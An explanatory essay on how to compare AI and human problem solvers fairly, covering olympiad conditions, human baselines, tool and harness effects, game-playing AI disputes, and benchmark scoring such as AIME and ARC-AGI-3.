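# Comparing machine and human problem solvers fairly: calculators, references and parallel computation

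## The human score and the conditions behind it

Researchers usually judge how well a computer solves problems by comparing its score with people's scores on the same problems. Such comparisons are common in artificial intelligence (AI), where a developer may announce that a new system performs at the level of a medal-winning student. The value of such a claim depends on what each side could use while working, including calculators, books, time, money, colleagues and second tries. People and computers seldom have the same resources, and changing either side's resources can change its score substantially.

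Writing on Mastodon in July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao used a school competition to explain the difficulty. That month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores for their systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world contest for high-school students. In Tao's view, AI capability spreads over several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance a system gets and on how its developers report the results. He wrote that people are tempted to treat it as a single quantity, so that a given task is either within reach of current systems or not.

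### The same six students under other rules

Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *General Regulations* (2025), each country sends up to six students, who work alone. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Besides the pen and paper Tao mentions, students may bring drawing instruments such as rulers and compasses, but not books, tables, calculators, computers or protractors. They may ask the jury written questions in the first half hour, and they may not contact their team leader until the second paper is over. The organisers generally turn down requests for extra time, a separate room or a computer to write on if other contestants could benefit from the same thing.

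A gold medal in 2025 required 35 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions. According to Scientific American, only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, five of them with perfect scores.

Tao then keeps the students and the problems the same and changes the other conditions. His series of posts, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reprinted in full in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, contains seven changes.

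The students might get several days for each problem. A student who would have been stuck when the exam ended could then sleep on the problem, try more approaches, and check the finished proof for gaps. Tao adds a science-fiction version in which the exam still lasts four and a half hours in the outside world, but the team leader puts the students into an expensive, energy-intensive machine where months or years pass. An outside observer could truthfully report that the team kept to the time limit.

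Or the leader, who is often a professional mathematician, might rewrite the questions beforehand in a form the students find easier to work with. Leaders already do something similar when they prepare translations for their own teams, but the jury has to approve every translation before the contest.

The students might have unlimited use of calculators, computer algebra packages (programs that manipulate formulas), formal proof assistants (programs that check whether every step of a proof follows), textbooks and internet search. These are not equally useful. A pocket calculator would probably help little with a problem that asks for a proof. A student with a proof assistant can check whether her argument holds before handing in the paper, provided she can write it in the program's language. A textbook may contain the lemma that the problem setters wanted her to find herself.

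The six might work on one problem together and share partial progress and dead ends, so that nobody spends an hour on an approach a teammate has already ruled out. The leader might also point them towards promising approaches and step in when one of them stays too long on a poor one. This is speculation, but experienced guidance on which approach to try could easily help more than all the software, because choosing the approach is so much of the difficulty.

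The last two changes alter only what the judges see. In the first, all six students give their solutions to the leader, who submits only the best one for each problem, so the team gets credit for a problem if any of the six solved it. Emily Riehl (2025), in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, compares this to the way AI systems often generate several solutions and submit the one they grade highest. In the second, a leader whose students have produced nothing satisfactory submits nothing, and the team withdraws with no record that it took part. Suppose that ten teams each have a one-in-five chance of a gold-medal result. On average, two succeed and eight withdraw, so the public record shows two entrants and two golds.

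The students still write the solutions in every version. Tao thinks a student or team who might not always reach bronze under the standard rules could reliably reach gold under some of the others. Nobody has run this experiment, so the size of the improvement is his judgement. The marking scheme makes it plausible, because one more complete solution takes a student from 28 points to 35, and in 2025 that was the difference between missing gold and winning it. He advised caution about simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, unless they are tested by a controlled method that the competing teams did not choose themselves. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the developers had not disclosed in advance, and said he had no single result in mind.

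Mowshowitz accepted these objections as valid but thought that they changed little. He argued that 99.99% of high-school students would still almost always score zero if they were given nearly all of the advantages at once, excluding proof assistants, internet search and hints clear enough to give away the first point. He has no experiment either, but the claim is hard to doubt. It doesn't contradict Tao's claim, which is about students who already do olympiad mathematics. The conditions can decide whether those students win bronze or gold, but they make very little difference to a teenager picked at random. A careless comparison can therefore still show that a machine is far ahead of the average teenager, but not that it is level with a gold medallist, because the conditions can affect scores much more at that level.

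### What a score belongs to

Applying this to computers requires four terms. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers; an olympiad paper would be a very small one. A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and the models discussed here mostly take in and produce text. A model can't open a file or start another program on its own. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it the task, keeps its notes and runs its tools. A *tool* is anything outside the solver, whether person or machine, that does part of the work, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine.

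An *attempt* is one run at one problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this a "trial" in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and its engineers run several for each task because a model's output varies from run to run. A system that succeeds in three attempts out of four will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so there is no plain yes-or-no answer to whether it "can do" the task. The guide also points out that evaluating an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps, involves evaluating the model and the harness together.

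In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that if the harness counts, improving the software around a model raises the intelligence that testers attribute to it. This is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose the inner workings, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the bare model would poorly predict how the system performs in use. But a tool can change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, a test of its memory measures how well it searches instead.

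A *human baseline* is the score that a stated group of people gets on a task under stated conditions, used to interpret a machine's score. A baseline lets evaluators tell whether 10% on a benchmark is a strong result or a poor one (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

The choice of human group matters as much as the equipment. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine. Olympiad contestants are far from representative, since each country picks a handful through a national competition. The same machine answers could accurately be reported as far above the first group's score and below the second's.

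*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models, calls for developers who cite a human baseline to state how many people took part, how long they had, how long they spent on average, and what they had access to, such as the internet or biological design tools. It also calls for developers to report any important difference between the people's test and the machine's.

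*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate published AI research, shows why the conditions behind a human score matter. Its human participants each had one graphics processor and a four-week window in which to work part-time. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT but not websites on a forbidden list. Timesheets tracked their hours, including those when experiments ran unattended overnight. OpenAI's model o1, which ran for 36 hours, led early but gained little after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper, and moved ahead after 24 hours. Which side won therefore depended on whether the comparison stopped after a few hours or after two days.

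A score describes how a solver did under particular conditions. "35 points" is short for 35 points earned in nine hours by someone working alone with a ruler and compasses.

### Why a computer makes this harder

Most of these conditions are automatically the same for two human contestants, since each has one brain and one pair of hands and can't be copied during the contest. A country that wants another student of gold-medal standard has to find one and train that student for years, whereas a developer who wants another copy of a model only has to load the same file onto another machine. Running the second copy takes as much computing as running the first, but the training doesn't have to be repeated. The copies can all work at once, and the developer can discard the output of most of them.

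Connecting a model to other programs also takes little work. A student has to learn an algebra package before she can use it, whereas a programmer can connect one to a model's harness with a modest amount of code. Some systems can also call on other AI systems, as Burnell and colleagues note, which makes it hard to separate the solver from its tools.

Even a single attempt is hard to define. Google described its olympiad system as using "parallel thinking", in which it explores and combines several possible solutions before answering. One could count that as one student with several ideas or as six students in conversation. Mowshowitz considers it entirely fair for AI systems to run many processes in parallel, because they can do so in the real world, and he compares this to a person firing many neurons at once. The first reason is a good one if the question is what the system can do in use.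 The comparison with neurons is weaker. A student can't add neurons, so a person's attempt has a more or less natural size, but a developer decides how many processes go into a machine's attempt and can double the number if the budget allows.

It is also harder to check how an AI system produced its answers. An invigilator can watch a student for four and a half hours and notice a calculator. In a statement that Riehl quotes, the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that his organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including how much computing was used and whether any human had been involved.

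People have begun to work with the machines they are measured against. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on building AI agents, had two people solve each task using a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, and compared them with an automated system running the same model. The system did worse than the better of the two human attempts on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. Two people are a small sample for a baseline, and because both sides used the same model, the result is mainly evidence of what a person adds to the model rather than how a person does without it.

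The conditions that most need stating are these:

| Condition | A student at the olympiad | What another solver might have |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Writing and drawing instruments | Calculators, algebra packages, code, proof assistants |
| References | Memory alone | Textbooks, web search, a store of earlier solutions |
| Attempts | One script, handed in as it stands | Many attempts at once, with only the best submitted |
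| Time | Four and a half hours for three problems | Days, or many copies working through the same few hours |
| Money | No way to buy a better score in the room | As much computing, or as many hours of paid work, as the budget covers |
| AI help for the people | None | A chatbot or coding assistant, possibly the very model under test |

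## What the comparison is meant to find out

Which of these conditions should be the same for both sides depends on what the comparison is meant to find out. Suppose an accountant and a language model each prepare the same hundred tax returns. With no tools or books, the accountant gets 70 right and the model gets 60. With her usual software and reference works, the accountant gets 90, while the model, with a code interpreter and web search, gets 97. The model also costs much less per return, but the firm's insurer requires a person to check all its work, and the checking costs more than the accountant did. In this example, the accountant is better at tax unaided, the model is better when both have their tools, and the firm should still keep the accountant.

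### Matched conditions, usual equipment and equal cost

Under *matched conditions*, both sides get the same tools, references, time and number of attempts. The argument for them is the usual argument for a controlled experiment. If only one side has software, the software may explain the difference in scores. To find out who has more of the ability under test, an experimenter has to keep everything else equal. Burnell and colleagues want this for human baselines, and would even show people any worked examples the machine gets.

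*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research taste, or roughly the judgement of which experiments are worth running, is unusually careful about matching conditions. Experts and AI systems had the same computing budget and the same clock time, and the model Opus 4.8 wrote the code for both, so a fast programmer had no advantage. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, because that was the ability being tested. The researchers also paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. That seems sensible, since a model has already been trained on a great deal of text, but the principle of equal conditions can't settle whether four hours or sixteen is the right amount. *AppSci-Bench* aims to match conditions only "as closely as practicable". Its human participants could question the same simulated business user as the automated system, and had a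 soft limit of four hours.

A matched test often describes a situation that never occurs, such as an accountant preparing a client's tax return from memory. Under *usual equipment*, each side works with whatever it would have in real work, so the comparison shows which does the job better. Taking away the accountant's software would lower her score for reasons unrelated to the job, and so would separating a model from its harness. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that testers can underestimate people just as they can underestimate models. It suggests giving people more time, internet access, calculators, specialised tools and strong incentives such as money. It also suggests that test designers imitate, where possible, the conditions of the people who might actually misuse chemistry or biology. The drawback of usual equipment is that nobody can tell whether an advantage came from the solver or from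 its tools.

An employer may instead want to know whom to hire, which an *equal cost* comparison addresses by giving each side the same budget. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, point out that a machine with superhuman scores is an impractical replacement for a person if it costs several times as much to run. The comparison also has to include all the costs. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) warns that two teams can work for the same number of hours and still use very different resources. Its list of resources covers workers, software licences, processor time, tokens (the fragments of text by which developers meter a model's use) and human attention, and it rules out treating human review as free. The cost of human review decided the matter for the tax firm. An equal-cost result also goes out of date whenever wages or computing prices change, even if neither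 side has improved at the work.

### The argument that complete fairness is impossible

Canaan and colleagues, who study games, think no standard can be completely fair. They argue that no fair comparison could ever settle whether a machine has human-level intelligence. They start from a common idea in sport, that a contest is unfair if circumstances that shouldn't affect the game substantially favour one side. Chess would be unfair if players got better pieces for lifting heavier weights, but nobody complains that weightlifting favours the strong. They then list seven dimensions on which a person and a machine can differ:

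| Dimension | What would have to be equal | How it can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The information each side receives about the game | A complete list of objects and positions, or pixels on a screen |
| Output | Available actions, reaction speed and precision | Direct commands, or a hand on a mouse |
| Experience | Time spent on this game and related ones | Practice against oneself, or years of human opponents |
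| Knowledge | Material that others compiled beforehand | Tables of openings and endgames, or memory |
| Compute | Computational power | Far more positions examined before each move |
| Psychological | Exposure to fear, fatigue and mood | A chess champion needs rest; his computer opponent doesn't |
| Common-sense | General knowledge of the world | Knowing that dragons are dangerous and coins worth collecting |

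Several of these are hard even to measure. Computation is hard to compare by energy use, though that seems a natural unit, because nobody can easily separate the energy a brain spends on chess from the energy it spends keeping the body going. Counting the positions each side examines would heavily favour computers. There is also no sensible way to give a program stage fright, since adding random errors at tense moments would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. Fatigue affects tests outside games too. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of an algorithm that can look for pedestrians in picture after picture without tiring. A human driver tires, but also can't help using everything she knows about how pedestrians behave. Common sense heavily favoured people in 2019, but a present-day language model has no difficulty with dragons.

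The paper's most detailed examples are two video games. In StarCraft II, a war game, each player directs many units at once in real time. In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaStar had won ten private games against two professionals, TLO and MaNa. It then lost a live game to MaNa. In a blog post the next month, Irpan (2019) explained the two main complaints. AlphaStar received information about everything within sight of its units, anywhere on the map, whereas a person sees a small overview map and one part of the battlefield at a time, and has to keep moving the view.

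The other complaint concerned speed, which players measure in actions per minute. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* quoted DeepMind's figures but advised readers to be sceptical of them. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* objected that a count of actions doesn't measure mouse accuracy or separate combat actions from the rest. A modest average could also include short bursts faster than any human hand could manage.

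DeepMind had removed the program's whole-map view for the live game. One game against an altered program is too little evidence to conclude that the view was responsible for its wins in the other ten.

OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, provoked sharper complaints. As Canaan and colleagues recount, the program constantly received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, while a person has to click on each unit to see them. It could also specify an ability and a target directly, where a person needs several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement. The news site Motherboard called this "basically cheating", because tournaments had disqualified people for using programmable mice. OpenAI held the program to a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, comparable to a person's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook thought that some of its interruptions and coordinated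 attacks still looked impossible for people. The early matches also left out parts of the game, including most of the playable characters. In April 2019 a later version beat the world champions. It then won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public over four days, although one team beat it ten times in a row.

Canaan and colleagues conclude from such cases that success at a single game can't establish human-level intelligence. They add that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history of experiences.

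Canaan and colleagues are right about the single game, since a program that beats everyone at Go may be unable to play on a board of another size. But the demand for a nearly human machine has much less force against a narrower question, such as who plays better Go. Two human players don't match on all seven dimensions either, and nobody says their games can't be compared. The paper also supplies a counterexample in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which needed a human assistant to enter the position and move its stones. Canaan and colleagues say it would be hard to argue that a camera and a robotic arm would have made it a better player or the match fairer. So unequal input and output don't matter here, and a comparison can answer the narrower question fairly without being fair in every respect. The task is to decide which of the seven dimensions are relevant to the question. Some narrow questions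 will still be hard to answer. For example, nobody can say who plays better Go for the same amount of computation without a way to measure how much computation a brain uses on the game.

The phrase "human-level intelligence" is part of the difficulty. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, use "human-level" for accuracy that equals or exceeds people's, and "human-like" for similar patterns of error, doubt and disagreement. A program that solves mathematics problems by methods no person would use can be human-level without being human-like. It makes sense to ask for a nearly human machine when studying likeness, but a comparison of accuracy doesn't require that resemblance, as long as the task is stated. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes contradictory headlines about AI and people partly to the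 mix of tasks in each benchmark and the choice of human group.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, say that human and computer performance are, in a sense, incomparable. In one of their examples, studies often score doctors on a yes or no for each X-ray, while a diagnostic program produces a degree of confidence, so its score depends on the threshold chosen for "yes". This is a real problem, but an experimenter could reduce it by asking the doctors how confident they are. LaCroix and Luccioni also call for testing humans and computers under similar conditions, which would be pointless if no comparison could succeed.

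Canaan and colleagues also concede that the impossibility of complete fairness doesn't make achievements in games meaningless or benchmarks with unequal conditions worthless. After a milestone, researchers usually go on to build systems that rely less on human expertise or extreme reaction speeds. They also accept that acting very fast on more information than a person could process may be extremely desirable outside games. If so, usual equipment is the right standard for at least some questions.

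### Skill in a person, unfairness in a machine

According to the same paper, sports officials regulate input and output, for instance with weight divisions and bans on performance-enhancing drugs. They mostly do not regulate the other dimensions, because spectators count them as skill. People admire a player who knows more about the game, calculates more moves ahead or stays calmer under pressure, but they may call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

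This double standard has some justification. A person's memory and calculation are usually evidence of other abilities. Somebody who can beat the best Go players can surely also play on a smaller board, or lose on purpose if asked. A program that beats them may not be able to do either, so people who want to predict what else it can do have reason to be less impressed by its victory, though they would learn more by testing it on the smaller board. People also admire effort, and a computer needs no self-discipline to memorise a table of endgames. That is a reason to give the prize to the person, but neither argument shows that the machine plays worse chess.

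A former semi-professional StarCraft player made a similar objection in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. The player argued that skill at the game is simply the ability to work out very quickly which actions to take, so complaining about AlphaStar's speed misses the point. This seems right about the speed of decisions but not about the speed of clicking, since a professional may know exactly what to do before her hand can do it.

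If critics subtract every advantage a machine has, nothing will remain to compare. Canaan and colleagues make this point with the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language. By similar reasoning, anyone can describe a machine's whole game as mere calculation, and then no machine could ever master anything. Critics can also score a nonhuman's performance against an inflated idea of what people can do, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. For example, a critic might mock a machine's arithmetic mistakes without checking how often people make them.

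### Is it still the same game?

Somebody still has to decide which advantages to take away. The roboticist Peter Stone approached this through RoboCup, a competition whose organisers hope to field robots that can beat the best human soccer team by 2050. In *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) asked what the robots would have to preserve for the match to still be soccer. In *The human in the loop*, Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024), including Stone, give two examples of what would spoil it: a goalkeeper the size and shape of the goal, and an attacker that loads the ball into a cannon. The current FIFA rules don't restrict a player's size or shape, but nobody would be particularly impressed by robots that won this way.

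The aim is a set of rules under which most people would agree that the winning robots had won at soccer. Stone and his co-authors therefore proposed that no robot be too fast, strong or precise to count as human-like, that teammates differ somewhat in their abilities, and that they communicate only by sounds a person could hear. The robots' coach would work under conditions similar to a human coach's. Rossi and colleagues think chess and Go were much simpler in this respect, because a win counted however the computer chose its moves.

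StarCraft falls in between, since it tests both decisions and manual skill. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* argues that the game's designers had human reaction times and action rates in mind, so removing those limits "changes the nature of the game". In October, DeepMind (2019) announced a new AlphaStar that viewed the map through a camera, as people do, under action limits that DeepMind had worked out with TLO. According to Vice's *DeepMind's StarCraft II AI Is Now Better Than 99.98% of Human Players*, it could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, and had a delay of 110 milliseconds before acting on what it observed. A five-second cap limits short bursts of rapid actions, which would not show up in an average over a whole game.

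The new version still reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of players (the figure in the headline has an extra nine). This result is stronger evidence of good decisions than the ten wins in January, because superhuman clicking and a view of the whole map can explain less of it.

Stone's test relies on people agreeing about what a game is for, and enthusiasts may disagree. It is also of little use outside games. For example, if a tax return is correct, the client doesn't care whether the preparer could have done the work the way a human would.

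### Abilities that a test can hide

Unequal conditions can also make a solver look less able than it is. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. For example, a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

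Babies may drop their favourite toys only because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed infants a puppet show in which some objects floated without support, the infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Removing a physical limitation from a test can also confirm a difference in ability. A chimpanzee might fail to learn English because its vocal tract can't produce the sounds, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

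Firestone applies this to programs that recognise images, with three kinds of correction. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Researchers can make a program mistake a cat for a dog by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice, which looks like a profound difference between people and programs. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several programs, then searched for changes that still fooled the programs. The resulting cats looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them briefly called them dogs, so some of the original difference came from the limits of the human eye.

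Experimenters can also give people a machine's limitation. Programs confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The programs could only choose labels from a fixed list, which didn't include descriptions like "grey bars over a swirl". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice, the participants agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

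The remaining correction is to use different materials for people and programs. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks past a certain size. Programs' accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces, but experimenters had selected those pieces by testing people. When others selected pieces by testing the programs, the programs' accuracy dropped sharply too. This is a problem for taking "matched conditions" literally, because giving people and programs the identical test had produced the misleading result.

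A test can hide human ability in the same way. Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense judgement, and on average their answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time. They scored 45% on whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50%. People can presumably recognise support, but the benchmark had one official answer for something that most participants treated as a matter of degree. A machine that scored 90% on it therefore wouldn't have twice their social understanding.

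Some failures remain after researchers have made every correction they can think of. Firestone's example is a test of whether two simple shapes are the same. Nine image-recognition networks of a type then in common use barely did better than guessing, although people and networks had the same labels and nothing in the pictures obviously favoured people. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone took this as good evidence that networks of that design lacked the ability, though he allowed that a more accommodating test might still reveal it. Information travels in only one direction in those networks, and some researchers suspected that visual reasoning required feedback from later stages to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception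 in humans and machines*, found that such feedback might not be necessary.

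## Calculators, code and notes

A solver has to understand the question, find a method, carry out the calculation and check the result. A pocket calculator does only the calculation. A code interpreter, which runs programs on request, can also remove the need to find a method if there are few enough possible answers to try them all.

### One problem, solved twice

One problem on the 1986 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was to find the largest positive integer n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. Since n³ + 1000 = (n + 10)(n² − 10n + 100), n + 10 always divides n³ + 1000. n³ + 100 is 900 smaller, so n + 10 divides it only if n + 10 divides 900. The largest number that divides 900 is 900 itself, so n is 890. A student who solves the problem this way has almost nothing to calculate, so a calculator would barely help her.

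With code, she can get full marks without noticing anything about the problem or knowing why her answer is right. *American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME)*, a guide for students, describes a three-hour paper of 15 questions whose answers are all integers from 0 to 999. So she can write a short program that tries each n from 1 to 999, divides n³ + 100 by n + 10, and keeps the largest n that leaves no remainder. It prints 890 almost at once. The program doesn't prove that no larger number works, but she doesn't need that proof because no answer on the paper can exceed 999.

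She could even do this on a calculator, starting at 999 and working down. At ten seconds a try, she would reach 890 on the 110th try, after about 18 minutes. The exam allows an average of 12 minutes per question, so this would be a poor but not absurd use of her time.

Not every AIME problem can be solved this way. If the question asks for the area of a triangle, she can't test whether 437 is right until she has worked out how the area depends on the given information, and by then she has solved much of the problem.

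### The argument about code on the AIME

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the AIME, lets students bring writing utensils, blank scratch paper, rulers, compasses and erasers. It bans calculators and says that no question requires one.

Forecasters answering a public question about AI scores on MATH, a benchmark of school contest problems, disagreed about whether AI systems should follow the same rule or whether results obtained with code should count. One of the people who had collected the benchmark's human scores argued against counting them, because the problems were written for students without calculators and the human scores came from people without calculators. This person added that a solver with code could try a thousand options on many AIME questions, so the test would measure little more than the ability to write a simple script. They did not object to calculators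 on benchmarks drawn from exams that allow them.

Mathematicians use code to look for counterexamples, test conjectures before trying to prove them, and check finished proofs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists "formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem" among recent achievements with AI, and formal verification requires a proof assistant. A comparison that banned software would exclude that kind of work, and we would learn little from it about the systems people use.

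Both sides have a point, because one wants to measure unaided problem solving and the other wants to know what a system can do with its usual tools. But the AIME with code is also a poor test of mathematics with code, because its answers are always whole numbers below 1,000, and answers to research problems aren't restricted in this way. Measuring how well a solver uses software requires problems that remain difficult with software.

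The dispute also matters less for the AIME than it once did. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), OpenAI reported that its small model o4-mini scored 92.7% on the 2025 exam without tools and 99.5% with a Python interpreter. The model already solved nearly every problem without code, so code can't have replaced much insight.

### Four scores instead of two

To measure how a tool affects a comparison between people and a machine, an experimenter needs to test both with and without the tool, which gives four scores. The following scores are invented for illustration.

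| | Without code | With code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Machine | 50 | 85 | 35 |

With the same people and the same machine, the result depends on who has code. The machine loses by 10 points if neither side has it and wins by 10 if both do. A developer or a sceptic can also truthfully report a more extreme result, since the machine wins by 25 if only it has code and loses by 25 if only the people do.

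Each side's *gain* is its score with the tool minus its score without it. The machine gains 35 points and people gain 15, and this 20-point difference takes the machine from losing by 10 to winning by 10. Had both sides gained 15, the machine would have lost by 10 in either matched comparison. The developer's comparison counts the machine's gain but not the people's, which turns the 10-point deficit into a 25-point win.

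Gains are harder to compare when one side starts near the top. If people's scores rose from 90 to 98 out of 100 and the machine's from 50 to 60, the machine would have gained more points, but people would have eliminated four fifths of their errors and the machine only one fifth. Publishing all four scores is therefore better than publishing just the difference.

How much people gain from a tool also depends on practice. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes*. Students improved at both calculation and problem solving when they used calculators in lessons and tests. Results were mixed when the tests excluded calculators, though learning with them did no harm. Because these students had practised with calculators, the findings don't show how much calculators would help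 students who hadn't. A fair trial of code would need people who know how to program, especially if the developer has trained the machine to use an interpreter.

Some contests come close to collecting human scores both with and without calculators. One school contest's *Calculator Policy* bans calculators in its Sprint and Countdown rounds and permits them in its Target and Team rounds. But these are different events with different problems, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the gain from using a calculator. To measure that, an experimenter would have to give comparable students the same problems under both rules.

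### Is arithmetic an outside tool for a computer?

A language model can need a calculator even though it runs on chips that perform enormous numbers of multiplications every second. It uses those multiplications to work out which piece of text should come next, and can't use the chips directly to multiply two eight-digit numbers for a user. It has to write the answer digit by digit, like any other text, and it is more likely to make a mistake with long numbers, particularly if it doesn't write out the intermediate steps. A program that the model calls can do the multiplication exactly. Similarly, a person's brain does a lot of processing when she catches a ball, but she can't use that processing for long division.

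It isn't clear how often the best current models still get sums wrong. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on elementary tasks. The top five got 96% to 98% right in a single attempt, but on average they succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task only 85.8% of the time. A calculator gives the same answer every time. However, 73% of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, so most of this unreliability didn't come from arithmetic.

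In the dispute over MATH, someone objected that the calculator would run on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in theory contain a part that worked as a calculator. The reply, which seems right, was that exams ban calculators but allow mental arithmetic. If training has made a model good at arithmetic, it should be free to use that ability, as a student would be. But if the harness sends the arithmetic to a separate program, that program is a tool, even if it runs on the same chip.

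Outsiders can't always tell which of these has happened. The ARC Prize Foundation makes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that the testers give models no tools, but that a model might use its own tools on the developer's servers. In its testing policy, ARC Prize promises to declare any code execution that it enables itself, but this promise doesn't cover what developers do.

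### Scoring a game by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 is useful for studying the effect of code and notes because its makers tested people on the same games and have published results for the same model under different harnesses. Each game has several levels, played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. About ten members of the public tried each game, for up to 30 minutes.

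The benchmark scores each level by the number of actions taken. It divides the human median, counting only first-time players who completed the level, by the machine's number of actions and squares the result. The official scorer caps each level at 115%, as *VISTA* (2026) explains, and gives no credit for an unfinished level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the median person therefore gets 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

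Later levels count for more. The second counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels and people need ten actions on each. A machine takes ten actions on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, but never finishes the last. It scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or about 32%. If it had matched people on all four levels it completed, it would have scored 67%.

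To limit costs, the testers stop a machine once it has used five times the human median on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because squaring leaves little credit by then. That is true for the level itself, but the machine also loses the chance to try later levels, where it might have done better.

Humans can solve 100% of the games in the sense that at least two people completed each one, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried one of the public games solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. On the forum LessWrong, momom2 complained that the benchmark guarantees a high human score by taking its baseline only from people who succeeded. That is a fair criticism of the 100% figure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3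 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a lower human score, but the low completion rates in some games make the estimate believable.

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. Reasoning and calls to other programs don't count, so a machine that can run code can simulate thousands of moves without adding to its total. A person can also think ahead without using actions, but she has to do it in her head.

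Under these rules, code can raise a model's score enormously on one problem and not at all on another. A harness from Duke University let a model run Python programs to search and reorganise the record of its earlier moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% in another game. An experimenter therefore needs many problems to estimate the gain from a tool. The first milestone prize in ARC Prize (2026)'s competition also went to a system that writes and runs Python, built on a small open-source model.

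*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from the Opus result that models can perceive the games well enough. Its evidence shows this for the game in which the harness helped, but the model might have misread the other game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores on the benchmark depend on perception rather than planning.

### Scratch paper and memory

A student at the AIME can do rough work on paper and look back at it. A model's nearest equivalent is its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. When a task produces more text than fits, the harness must select which parts to keep.

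OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of the moves and some brief notes. This is like taking away a student's rough work after every line of an exam and leaving her only the results. Once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both settings, so that its model GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and the software summarised old text instead of deleting it (*compaction*). The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

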